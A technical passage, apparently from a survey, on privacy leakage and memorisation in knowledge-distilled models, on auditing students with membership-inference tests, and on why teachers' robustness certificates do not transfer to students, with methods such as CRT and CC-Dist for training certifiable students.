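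The average over all seven tests was lower, at 0.61 for the largest GPT-2 student and 0.58 for the smallest. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the tests identified 7.4% of members on average in the largest student. This leak is small, but Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the pipeline with and without each record, as the likelihood-ratio test does, so a stronger attack might find more.

Leakage also depended on the distillation method. Reverse KL leaked less than forward KL, and training on more student-written text leaked more. For the largest GPT-2 student, the AUC rose from 0.69 with no student-written text to 0.76 with only student-written text. DeepSeek's method uses both reverse KL and student-written text, so these results alone don't show whether it leaks more or less than ordinary distillation.

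### Whether distillation reduces memorisation

A model can reveal that a text was in its training data without being able to recite it. Studies of recitation seem to reach opposite conclusions about distillation.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web texts. They then distilled the teacher into a 1.4-billion-parameter student, using the same texts as the transfer set. For comparison, they trained a baseline of the student's size on those texts without a teacher. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

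| Share of texts memorised | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |
| By the baseline | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| By the teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |

The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the Pythia teacher had memorised but the baseline had not. Most of what the student memorised overall was easy text that compresses well and that the teacher and the baseline had also memorised.

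Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to soft labels. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the exact next token a high probability even when it can't model the text well, while distillation lets it stay uncertain. Soft labels can't be the whole explanation, because a student trained on text written by the teacher, a form of hard label, also memorised 0.07%.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that distillation increased memorisation. The teachers translated the source sentences of a large corpus, and the students trained on those translations. Compared with baselines of the same size trained on the original translations, the students reproduced 3.4% more of the originals exactly. They also had a 57% higher rate of extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the full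 original translation when given at most three-quarters of the source sentence. For example, one model produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" from Polish that meant only "the Trinidad and Tobago team". The students memorised less than their teachers on both measures.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the designs are side by side:

| Study | Did the student train on the teacher's inputs? | Compared with | Finding |
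| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jagielski and colleagues | No | The teacher | Lower average leakage, but little change for many records |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Guessing | Students leak membership |
| Borkar and colleagues | Yes | A same-size model trained on the same texts | Less recitation |
| Dankers and Raunak | Yes, with the teacher's translations | A same-size model trained on the original translations | More recitation |

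In the Pythia experiment, both the student and the baseline trained on the private texts. The result is useful to a developer who already plans to train a small model on those texts, because distillation would probably make the model reproduce less of them. In the first two studies, the student had access to the private records only through the teacher. A model trained on the student's data without the teacher would reveal nothing about those records, so any leakage came from distillation.

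Recitation and membership tests can also give different results. Zhang and colleagues found that membership tests worked best on creative writing and open-ended questions, but students recited the most on classification and on questions answered from a given passage. Similarly, a higher temperature made the membership attack of Jagielski and colleagues more successful but reduced recitation in the Pythia students. This is likely because a higher temperature passes on more of the teacher's small probabilities, which carry information about membership, while making the student less certain of any exact wording.

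The two studies of recitation still conflict, even though both included students trained on teacher-written text. The difference in task may explain the conflict. A source sentence largely determines its translation, and the translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the original targets exactly, so their students were trained on many of those targets. The Pythia teacher continued only 0.33% of the web texts exactly. The translation students also translated better than the baselines, which could explain some of the extra exact matches, though probably not the 57%. Neither study varied the task, so this explanation is untested.

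They do agree that teacher-written text can pass on what only the teacher had memorised. The Pythia student trained on such text memorised 50 texts that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, compared with 18 for the student trained on soft labels. But soft labels carry more information about records the student is never trained on, so neither is safer in every respect.

Recitation seems to depend mostly on the student seeing the text. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 texts that the Pythia student had memorised from its transfer set and distilled the same teacher again, the new student memorised only four texts. A developer could find most such texts in advance, because a simple classifier that used each text's compressibility and the teacher's perplexity caught every memorised text in its test samples. At the reported error rate, it would also flag about 2,000 harmless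 texts in a million, which a developer could easily do without.

### Records in the transfer set

Distillation does little to protect the records used to train the student. Jagielski and colleagues tried to identify a student's training images using teachers they had trained on similar data. Even without access to the real teacher, the attack identified up to 1% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

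*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studies a less obvious case in on-policy distillation. The student sees only a question and writes its own answer. The teacher also sees a reference answer, such as a doctor's confidential notes, and uses it when assigning probabilities to the student's text. The attacker has a question and its reference answer and wants to find out whether they were used to train the student. The teacher's own training data play no role here.

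Ordinary tests check whether the student gives the reference answer an unusually high probability. They miss most of the leakage, because the student never trained to reproduce that answer. Lu and colleagues instead had the student write eight new answers to each question and compared its probability for each token with those of eight reference models trained in the same way without the record. The gap at a token is

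d = log p_student − max_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability from reference model k. The score is the average gap, with negative gaps multiplied by 0.04. For example, if four tokens have gaps of 0.5, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, the plain average is −0.1, but the score is (0.5 − 0.04 × 0.9)/4 = 0.116. The small weight matters because the signal is sparse. On one mathematics model, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap.

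Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, the new test had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older test for each student. When the older tests also used the newly written answers, their best average rose to 0.826, so most of the improvement came from examining what the student writes. A version that used only text, without probabilities, had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85.

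The attacker in these experiments had extensive access, including to the teacher, the training settings and similar data for the reference models. A company auditing its own student has all three.

### How to audit a student

An audit should start before training, when the developer randomly holds out some records as non-members, so that members and non-members differ only in whether the pipeline used them. The developer needs to measure leakage separately for the teacher's training data, the transfer set, and any other data the teacher receives while labeling.

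*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) illustrates the problem with drawing members and non-members from different sources. The paper compares 12 teacher-student pairs and concludes that teachers protect their training data better than students do. For BERT, however, the members came from books and the non-members from instructions published in 2024. One test was right only 10% of the time on the BERT teacher. Reversing its answers would make it right 90% of the time, but it was probably distinguishing books from instructions rather than members from non-members. The paper also sets the cut-off for each test at random, subject to a minimum share of examples on each side. Lower accuracy in these results therefore does not mean better protection.

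The reference models should go through the whole pipeline, including distillation. Comparing a student with its starting point is a much weaker test. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, that comparison gave an AUC of 0.513, while comparing the student with the average of eight fully trained reference models gave 0.853 on the same text.

The developer should run several tests, including one for recitation and one on text that the student generates. Running the same tests on the teacher shows whether they work. If a test detects nothing in a teacher that has clearly memorised its data, a negative result for the student is not evidence that the student doesn't leak.

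The report should give the share of training-set members that the test identifies at a low false-positive rate and, where the budget allows, the test's accuracy on each record, because averages can hide the people most at risk. Suppose a test is right 50% of the time for 9,990 records and 95% of the time for the other ten. Its average accuracy is 50.05%, which looks like guessing.

### What a clean audit does not show

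An attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, which the developer can express as a value of ε. With δ negligible, the limit that DP sets on membership inference rearranges to

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

Lu and colleagues report results from two tests on the same mathematics student. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the ordinary loss test identified 0.6% of members, so an audit using only that test would have found no evidence of leakage. The new test identified 41.8% at the same rate, so any valid ε for that student would have to be at least ln 41.8, or about 3.7, before allowing for sampling error. That error is considerable, because 1% of the 512 non-members is only about five records.

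A small sample can also miss recitation. The Pythia student recited 0.07% of its training texts, or roughly 700 of the million. An audit of 1,000 random texts would have missed all of them about half the time.

A clean audit result also applies only to the student and records tested. A new transfer set, a different temperature or a larger student can change the leakage, so the developer has to repeat the audit after any such change.

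A clean audit is stronger evidence of privacy when the student was trained with DP, which provably limits what a better test could find. An audit alone sets no such limit. When Lu and colleagues trained three students with DP at ε of about 8, the AUC of their test fell to between 0.49 and 0.51, though the students also lost much of the improvement from distillation. A better test may find more leakage, but at that ε, with negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in 10,000 can correctly flag at most about 30% of members.

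## Why a student needs its own robustness certificate

A robustness certificate is a proof about one function, and distillation produces a different function. A teacher's certificate can still imply something about the student if the developer can bound how much the two models differ near the certified input. Finding that bound is often about as much work as certifying the student directly.

### Bounds computed through the layers

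A classifier gives each class a logit and predicts the class with the highest one. For the class predicted at an input x, the margin at any point is that class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. If the margin stays above zero at every point within distance R of x, the prediction can't change there. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes verifiers, which are programs that look for the smallest value the margin can take.

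The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which works out the range of values each neuron can take, one layer at a time. Suppose a tiny network receives a single number x and computes

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x)

margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

At x = 1, the margin is 0.5. Certifying a radius of 0.1 requires a positive margin for every x from 0.9 to 1.1. Over that range, h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is at most 1.1, so the margin is at least 0.8 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 0.2, and the radius is certified. For a radius of 0.2, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.1, so it cannot certify this radius, although the true margin never falls below 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, at x = 0.8, with the highest h₂, at x = 1.2, and no single input produces both.

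Linear bound propagation reduces this problem by keeping the bounds as linear functions of the input. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the resulting lower bound on the margin:

A·x + c − R·‖A‖

Here A and c come from the network's weights and the bounds already found for its neurons. ‖A‖ is the Euclidean length of A if R is a Euclidean distance, or the sum of the absolute values in A if R limits the change to each pixel separately. In the tiny network, A = 1 and c = −0.5, so the bound at a radius of 0.2 is 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is exact.

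The bound is exact because both neurons stay above zero over the whole range. If a neuron could be on or off, the verifier has to either replace the bend in the neuron's function with straight lines, which loosens the bound, or handle the two cases separately, which can double the number of cases for each such neuron. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every network.

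A verifier can fail to certify a model that is robust. De Palma reports that this is typical of adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs that an attack has perturbed. These networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can't certify them in a reasonable time, so even a very robust teacher may have no certificate.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a classifier without looking inside the network. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, have the network f classify each copy, and take the most common answer. This majority vote defines a new, smoothed classifier g:

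g(x) = argmax_c Pr[f(x + noise) = c]

Suppose f gives the top class to noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. The prediction of g then can't change within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 means 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

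The proof considers what happens when an adversary moves x by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the networks that give the top class to 90% of the original cloud, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that network, the probability of the top class falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A move of 0.2 is 0.8 standard deviations, so the top class still has at least Φ(1.28 − 0.8) = 68% of the vote. A move of 0.32 lowers that minimum to 50%, where another class could tie. The argument assumes nothing about f, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

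Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so it is estimated by sampling. The top class is guessed from 100 noisy copies of the input, and another 100,000 give a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the input gets no certificate. If 90% of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 89.7% and the radius is still about 0.32. With only 1,000 copies, the same 90% agreement gives a radius of about 0.28. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 here.

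Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so among 10,000 of them, up to ten could be wrong on average. They are also slow to compute, taking 110 seconds each on ImageNet.

A smoothing certificate covers the network's majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not its ordinary prediction on the clean image. To avoid running the network many times per image, a developer might train a student on the votes and run it once, without noise. That student has no smoothing certificate, regardless of its teacher's certified radius.

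### When the student's logits stay close to the teacher's

Suppose a teacher's margin is at least m everywhere within R of x, and each of the student's logits stays within η of the teacher's there. At worst, the predicted class's logit is η lower in the student and a rival's is η higher, so

student's margin ≥ m − 2η

If m is greater than 2η, the student is also robust within R. For example, with m = 1.5 and η = 0.6, the student's margin is at least 0.3. With η = 0.8, the bound is −0.1, so the student may or may not be robust within R.

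The bound on η must hold at every point within R of x, and a student's agreement with its teacher on the transfer set doesn't show that it does. The student in the earlier credit-score example matched its teacher on every query, but its radius at x = 1 was at most 0.1, compared with the teacher's 1.

A developer could try to prove a value of η with a tool that compares two networks over a whole region. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) shows that proving this kind of closeness is coNP-complete for networks built from neurons like those in the tiny example. In the worst case, it is as hard as verifying the student on its own. Faster tools exist for two networks with nearly the same weights, but according to the paper, they don't work when the networks' structures differ, such as when a student has fewer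 layers than its teacher.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MMT-ARD*, prove a bound that needs the mismatch only at x itself. With one teacher, it reads

student's margin at x + δ ≥ teacher's margin at x − 2Δ − 2L‖δ‖

Here Δ is the largest difference between the two models' logits at x, and L is the student's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast each of its logits can change as the input moves away from x. If the teacher's margin is 4, Δ is 0.5 and L is 3, the student is robust up to a distance of (4 − 2 × 0.5)/(2 × 3) = 0.5.

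This result is correct, but the teacher is unnecessary. Anyone with the student can measure its margin at x directly and divide it by 2L. This gives a radius at least as large as the one in the result, because the student's margin is always at least the teacher's margin minus 2Δ. The bound also doesn't use the teacher's certificate, and the hard part is finding L, which is a property of the student. Cohen and colleagues describe certificates based on a network-wide Lipschitz constant as very loose for expressive networks.

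### When the student's noisy votes match the teacher's

For smoothing, the relevant difference is the probability d that the two networks classify a noisy copy of x differently. The student chooses the teacher's top class whenever the teacher does and the two agree. It can therefore fail to choose that class with probability at most (1 − p) + d, where p is the teacher's probability for it. The student's own probability is at least p − d, and its radius is at least

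σ · Φ⁻¹(p − d)

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, published this result with a proof. For σ = 0.25 and a teacher with p = 0.9, it gives:

| Disagreement d | Student's probability, at least | Student's radius, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
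| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | None |

The value of d is specific to each input. A student might agree with its teacher on 98% of noisy images overall but on only half of the noisy copies of one image, and this method would then give no certificate for that image.

To estimate d, Ugare and colleagues save the teacher's answers on the noisy copies of x, run the second network on the same copies and count the disagreements. They then take an upper confidence limit on d. The chances of error add up, so if the limits on p and d each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the student's certificate has up to a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

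The student has to classify noisy copies of x whether or not we use the teacher's certificate, and those same runs show how often it picks the top class. Using the teacher's certificate can still save time if the two models rarely disagree, because a probability near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near 50%. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, estimating a probability of 5% to a given precision took 41,500 samples, compared with 216,900 for a probability of 50%. In their best case, reusing the original network's certificate cut the time to certify a modified network on 500 images from 2.91 hours to 0.71.

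These savings were for compressed copies of a network, which rarely disagree with the original. A student with a different architecture will probably disagree with its teacher more often, and every disagreement reduces the radius from the transfer bound, even when the student is right and the teacher is wrong. Suppose the student chooses the top class on 92% of the noisy copies and disagrees with the teacher on 15%. The transfer bound gives a radius of 0.17, while certifying the student directly gives about 0.35.

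### The KDIGA proof

One paper claims that a student can match its teacher's certificate without a separate check. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, propose knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA). It adds a third term to the usual distillation loss:

λ · ‖∇ₓ H(y, student(x)) − ∇ₓ H(y, teacher(x))‖

H is the cross-entropy with the true label y, and ∇ₓ is its gradient with respect to the input, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The student therefore learns to match both the teacher's answer at x and how the teacher's loss responds to small changes in x.

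The paper's Proposition 1 states that if the teacher is robust within δ, a perfect student trained with KDIGA is too. It rests on two assumptions:

- The student is perfect, meaning that its total loss is exactly zero on every example in the dataset.
- Both models are locally linear, meaning that their logits follow a straight line throughout the region where the teacher is robust.

In the proof, zero loss means that the student and teacher have the same outputs and the same loss gradients at x. Shao and colleagues conclude from the equal loss gradients that every logit has the same gradient in both models. Two linear functions with the same value and gradient at x are equal throughout the region, so the student predicts the same class as the teacher everywhere in it.

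No ordinary classifier can satisfy the first assumption. The total loss includes the student's cross-entropy with the true label, which is zero only if the student gives the right class a probability of exactly 1. Softmax never outputs exactly 1 with finite logits. The proof's second step also contradicts this assumption, because it requires the student's probabilities to differ from the true label.

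Suppose the developer drops that requirement and asks only that the outputs and loss gradients match. The second step then fails for three or more classes, because the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, and different logit gradients can have the same sum. Take a picture of a cat to which both models give 80% cat, 10% dog and 10% truck. The loss gradient in any direction is

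−0.2 · (cat's slope) + 0.1 · (dog's slope) + 0.1 · (truck's slope)

Suppose that in some direction the teacher's three logits all have slope zero, while the student's slopes are 0 for cat, 5 for dog and −5 for the third class. The 5 and −5 cancel in the student's loss gradient, so the gradient is zero for both models and the KDIGA term is also zero. The student's cat logit leads its dog logit by ln 8 = 2.08, so the student switches to "dog" at a distance of 0.42, while the teacher never switches. This happens even though both models are linear. With only two classes, this cancellation can't happen and the argument works.

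Local linearity is also a strong assumption. Networks like the tiny one above are linear in pieces, but a piece may be much smaller than the teacher's certified radius, and checking its size around x requires analysing the student. Even if both assumptions held, the proposition would cover only the dataset on which the student matches its teacher, not a user's new image.

The trained students were far from this ideal. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the KDIGA student had an average cross-entropy of 0.235 and a gradient mismatch of 0.587. Both would be zero for a perfect student. Within the attack radius of 8/255 per pixel, its loss departed from a straight line by up to 4.9. This is only indirect evidence against local linearity, because the loss is nonlinear even when the logits are linear.

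These models do not fit the proposition, under which the student would be at least as robust as its teacher. Under a standard attack at the same radius, the teacher classified 56.7% of test images correctly and the KDIGA student 17.8%, compared with 6.0% for a student trained by ordinary distillation. In a later version, *How and When Adversarial Robustness Improves in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that plain KDIGA gives robustness only against attacks that follow the gradient and that its students remain vulnerable to AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

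They also prove a bound that needs neither assumption. It limits the difference between the two models' losses under attack to a sum that includes how far each model's loss departs from a straight line. For the KDIGA student, that term alone is 4.9. A model may misclassify an image once its loss exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, so a bound this large can't certify anything.

Methods built to produce certifiable students certify the student itself instead of relying on such a proof. CRT (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, 2022) and De Palma's CC-Dist both do this after using a teacher during training.

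### After quantization or fine-tuning

A certificate can also become invalid when the developer changes the weights of the same model. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the constant in the tiny network's margin from 0.5 to 0.05. The prediction at x = 1 stays the same, but the margin at x = 0.9 is now −0.05, so the old certificate for a radius of 0.1 is false. A test on clean inputs such as x = 1 would not reveal this.

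Quantization usually changes a model less, but Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, warn that it can invalidate verified properties and amplify the effect of an input perturbation. Their tool proves a limit on how far a quantized network's output can differ from the original's anywhere in an input region. In a small example with 4-bit numbers, the largest difference was 0.067. If quantization changed each of a classifier's logits by no more than that, a certified margin above 0.134 would survive. But for classifiers the tool bounds only the change in the predicted class's logit, so the developer would also need to bound the changes in the other logits. Zhang, Song and Sun tested the tool on networks of 310 to 4,890 neurons, far smaller than most deployed models.

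For smoothing, Ugare and colleagues measured how often compressed networks disagree with the original. For an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, the average upper limit on d was 0.006 after 8-bit quantization and 0.09 after removing the smallest 20% of the weights. An image with p = 0.9 and a radius of 0.64 would keep a radius of at least 0.62 if d were 0.006 and at least 0.44 if d were 0.09. The limits on d are averages over 500 images, so the developer still has to measure d for each image that needs a certificate.

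The simplest policy is to certify the model last, using the exact weights and number format that users will run. In a pipeline like Nemotron 3.5 Super's, which quantizes the model and then distils it again to recover accuracy, a certificate issued before those steps would apply to a different model from the one users run.

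## Training a student that can be certified

A developer who needs a certified student can train it in a way that makes certification likely to succeed, then certify it directly. A teacher can make this training faster or the student more accurate.

### Robustness under attack, without a certificate

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether a student inherits its teacher's resistance to attacks. Their adversarially trained teacher classified 44.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a standard attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. When they distilled it using only clean images, a student with the same architecture scored 40.1% under the attack, and one with a fifth as many parameters scored 38.2%. Students of a teacher without adversarial training scored 0%.

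This inheritance was unreliable. A larger teacher scored 45.8% under attack, but its student scored only 5.5%. On CIFAR-100, the teacher scored 28.4% and the student 1.3%. Including true labels in the loss also reduced robustness. When they had 1% of the weight, the student that had scored 38.2% fell to 28.4%, and when they had 5%, it fell to 9.7%. The small true-label term that Hinton and colleagues recommended for accuracy can therefore remove most of the robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a similar failure even though the teacher and student shared an architecture. The teacher scored 42.5% under AutoAttack and the student 0.5%.

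Goldblum and colleagues proposed adversarially robust distillation (ARD), in which the student sees an attacked image and learns to give the teacher's answer for the clean one:

L = (1 − λ) · H(y, student(x)) + λ · T² · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x + δ))

Here δ is a perturbation found by attacking the current student. With ARD, the smaller student scored 50.2%, more than its teacher. A student trained with ARD from an ordinary teacher still reached 44.6%, so much of the robustness came from training the student on attacked images. ARD took 41 hours, about as long as adversarial training, while ordinary distillation took 5 hours.

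All these scores come from attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. None of the students had a certificate.

### Certified Robustness Transfer

Vaishnavi and colleagues designed Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT) for randomized smoothing, where the certified radius depends on how often a network chooses the top class on noisy copies of an image. Training methods that aim for a large radius are slow. One of them, SmoothMix, takes about five times as long as ordinary training. CRT uses such a method only for the teacher:

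1. Take a teacher trained for smoothing and a batch of training images.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise to each image, with the same standard deviation σ that the certificate will use.
3. Give the same noisy images to both models, and adjust the student to reduce the Euclidean distance between its probabilities and the teacher's.
4. After training, certify the student by sampling its votes on noisy copies of each test image.

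The student's training uses no labels and no attacks. Vaishnavi and colleagues compared students by average certified radius, counting a misclassified image as zero. Their CIFAR-10 teacher, a ResNet110 trained with SmoothMix, had an average radius of 0.550 at σ = 0.25. The table gives the average radius and training time for three newer architectures. The last column shows ordinary training on noisy images with the true labels.

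| Architecture | CRT | SmoothMix, no teacher | Noisy images, no teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNeXt | 0.558 (4.8 hours) | 0.516 (45.2 hours) | 0.474 (4.6 hours) |
| DLA | 0.554 (3.5 hours) | 0.551 (35.6 hours) | 0.521 (3.1 hours) |
| RegNetX | 0.564 (3.4 hours) | 0.538 (15.4 hours) | 0.487 (3.1 hours) |

CRT was about eight times faster than SmoothMix on average, not counting the 19 hours spent training the teacher. Including the teacher, CRT trained the three networks in 31 hours instead of 96, which is about three times faster. A developer without a teacher can train a small one first. This produced a ResNet110 student in 10 hours instead of 19, with an average radius of 0.540 instead of 0.550.

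The teacher's benefit is clearer in the comparison with training on noisy images alone, where using the teacher raised the average radius by 0.03 to 0.08 for nearly the same training time. CRT's lead over SmoothMix is less certain, because the paper reports no repeat runs and the two methods used different training settings. With CRT's settings, SmoothMix reached 0.528, 0.559 and 0.547, which puts it slightly ahead of CRT on DLA.

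### Chains of certified students

A CRT student can become the teacher of the next model. In a chain of three students that started from the teacher with an average radius of 0.550, the students' average radii were 0.558, 0.570 and 0.559, so there was no sign of decay.

Vaishnavi and colleagues also built a chain of four students from a different teacher, whose average radius was 0.552. The students reached 0.557, 0.565, 0.559 and 0.535. The last was a vision transformer, which probably explains the drop. A transformer distilled directly from the first teacher reached only 0.515, and one trained without a teacher reached 0.416.

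Each student in a chain gets its own certificate, so the third student's certificate doesn't depend on the first two students. A developer who relied on transfer bounds instead would lose some of the guaranteed radius at every step. Suppose a teacher chooses the top class on 90% of the noisy copies of an image, and each of three successive students disagrees with its predecessor on 5% of them. The third student would be guaranteed to choose that class on at least 75% of the copies, and the guaranteed radius would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

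### How the teacher limits a CRT student

On ImageNet, the students ended up close to their teachers and well below what their own architecture could achieve. The teachers here were small ResNet18 networks and the students larger ResNet50 networks, with σ = 0.5 and 500 test images:

| Teacher's training method | Teacher | CRT student | Student's architecture, trained directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
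| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |
| MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |

A stronger teacher helped, but the student still didn't match direct training. A RegNetX student reached an average radius of 0.788 with a ResNet50 teacher at 0.799, while the same RegNetX network reached 0.877 when trained directly.

The teacher's training method must also suit smoothing. Vaishnavi and colleagues tried a teacher trained with CROWN-IBP, which uses bounds computed through the layers instead of noise. The teacher's average smoothing radius was 0.064, and its student's was 0.065.

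The paper's theoretical argument for CRT doesn't explain this pattern. Let q be the teacher's average probability for the correct class over noisy copies of an image, and p the student's. The paper derives

p ≥ −(q − p)

and concludes that reducing the gap q − p raises p. But if the student matches the teacher perfectly, the gap is zero and the bound becomes p ≥ 0, which is true of any probability. The derivation loses its content when it drops the teacher's own term, q. With that term kept in, the relation is exact:

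p = q − (q − p)

If q is 0.90 and the gap is 0.03, then p is 0.87. A small gap therefore keeps the student close to its teacher, whether the teacher is good or bad.

A smoothing certificate also needs the share of votes, v, instead of the average probability. Whenever the student chooses another class, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5. It follows that p ≤ v + 0.5 · (1 − v), or

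v ≥ 2p − 1

With p = 0.87, at least 74% of the votes go to the correct class, which gives a radius of 0.16 at σ = 0.25. The gap is known from training only for the training images, so a new image still needs CRT's last step.

### Training with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the simplest of the verification methods described earlier, can also serve as part of a training loss. Suppose each input to a layer has a range with centre c and half-width r. If the layer has weights W and biases b, its outputs have centres and half-widths

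c′ = W · c + b

r′ = |W| · r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, take a neuron that computes 2u − v, with u between 0.9 and 1.1 and v between 0.4 and 0.6. The output has centre 1.5 and half-width 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 1.2 and 1.8. If the neuron then replaces negative values with zero, the same rule applies to both ends of the range.

Replacing the actual margins in the cross-entropy with the resulting lower bounds gives a loss at least as high as any attack within the radius could cause. Training on this loss alone produces networks that are easy to certify but inaccurate. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, such a network classified 67.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images both classified correctly and certified by a verifier, was 56.0% at a radius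 of 2/255 per pixel. Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results, apparently because they make the loss harder to optimise.

Newer methods combine interval bounds with attacks. One of them, CC-IBP, calculates the loss from a mixture of the margin under attack and the interval bound:

m = (1 − α) · m_attack + α · m_interval

De Palma used α = 0.01 for a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255. Even a 1% weight on the interval bound can matter, because the bound may be very loose. Suppose there is one rival class, the margin under attack is 2 and the interval bound is −100. With α = 0.01, the mixture is 0.98, and the loss rises from 0.13 for the attack alone to 0.32. The mixture is not a valid bound on the margin, so a low loss does not certify the network, and a separate verifier has to do that after training.

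### CC-Dist

CC-Dist adds a teacher to CC-IBP. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student, and the loss compares their features, which are the values that enter the last layer. For each feature i, the teacher computes a value t_i from the clean image. The student's value under attack is mixed with the lower and upper ends of its interval, using the same α as above, to give a narrower range from l_i to u_i. The combined loss is

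L = L_CC-IBP + β · Σ_i max{ (l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)² }

where β is usually 5 divided by the number of features. If the teacher's value is 2, the student's value under attack is 1.8 and its interval runs from 0 to 12, then at α = 0.01 the range is 1.78 to 1.90. The lower end is further from the teacher's value, so the penalty before multiplying by β is about 0.05.

De Palma compared a student with its teacher on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The certified accuracy was measured on only the first 500 test images, because verifying an adversarially trained network is very slow.

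| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |

The teacher is hard to attack, but the verifier could almost never prove it robust within 600 seconds per image. The student's certified accuracy therefore came from the interval bounds in its own loss.

The teacher's contribution was much smaller. Over six runs on the full test set, adding the teacher raised certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, certified accuracy rose from 26.5% to 27.6% at 1/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by a percentage point, but certified accuracy did not clearly change. These gains may be slightly overstated because De Palma chose some settings, including the teacher, based on their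 results on the test images. The certificates are valid regardless of how De Palma chose the settings.

The teacher must be robust, but it doesn't need a certificate. With an ordinary teacher, the student's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.5%, lower than without any teacher, while its clean accuracy was almost the same as with a robust one. Increasing β, which makes the student imitate the teacher more closely, kept raising the student's clean accuracy at 2/255, but its certified accuracy peaked and then fell.

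### AD-CERT

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces a simpler method, AD-CERT, which combines the teacher term from ARD with the interval loss:

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x + δ)) + α · L_interval

Here the teacher influences only the student's answers under attack, while in CC-Dist it also influences the interval bounds. An earlier method, MTL-IBP, uses the same loss with the true label in place of the teacher's probabilities. The paper lists these results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, some of them from earlier work with different training settings:

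| Method | Uses a teacher? | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval bounds only | No | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| MTL-IBP | No | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CC-Dist | Yes | 81.6% | 64.6% |
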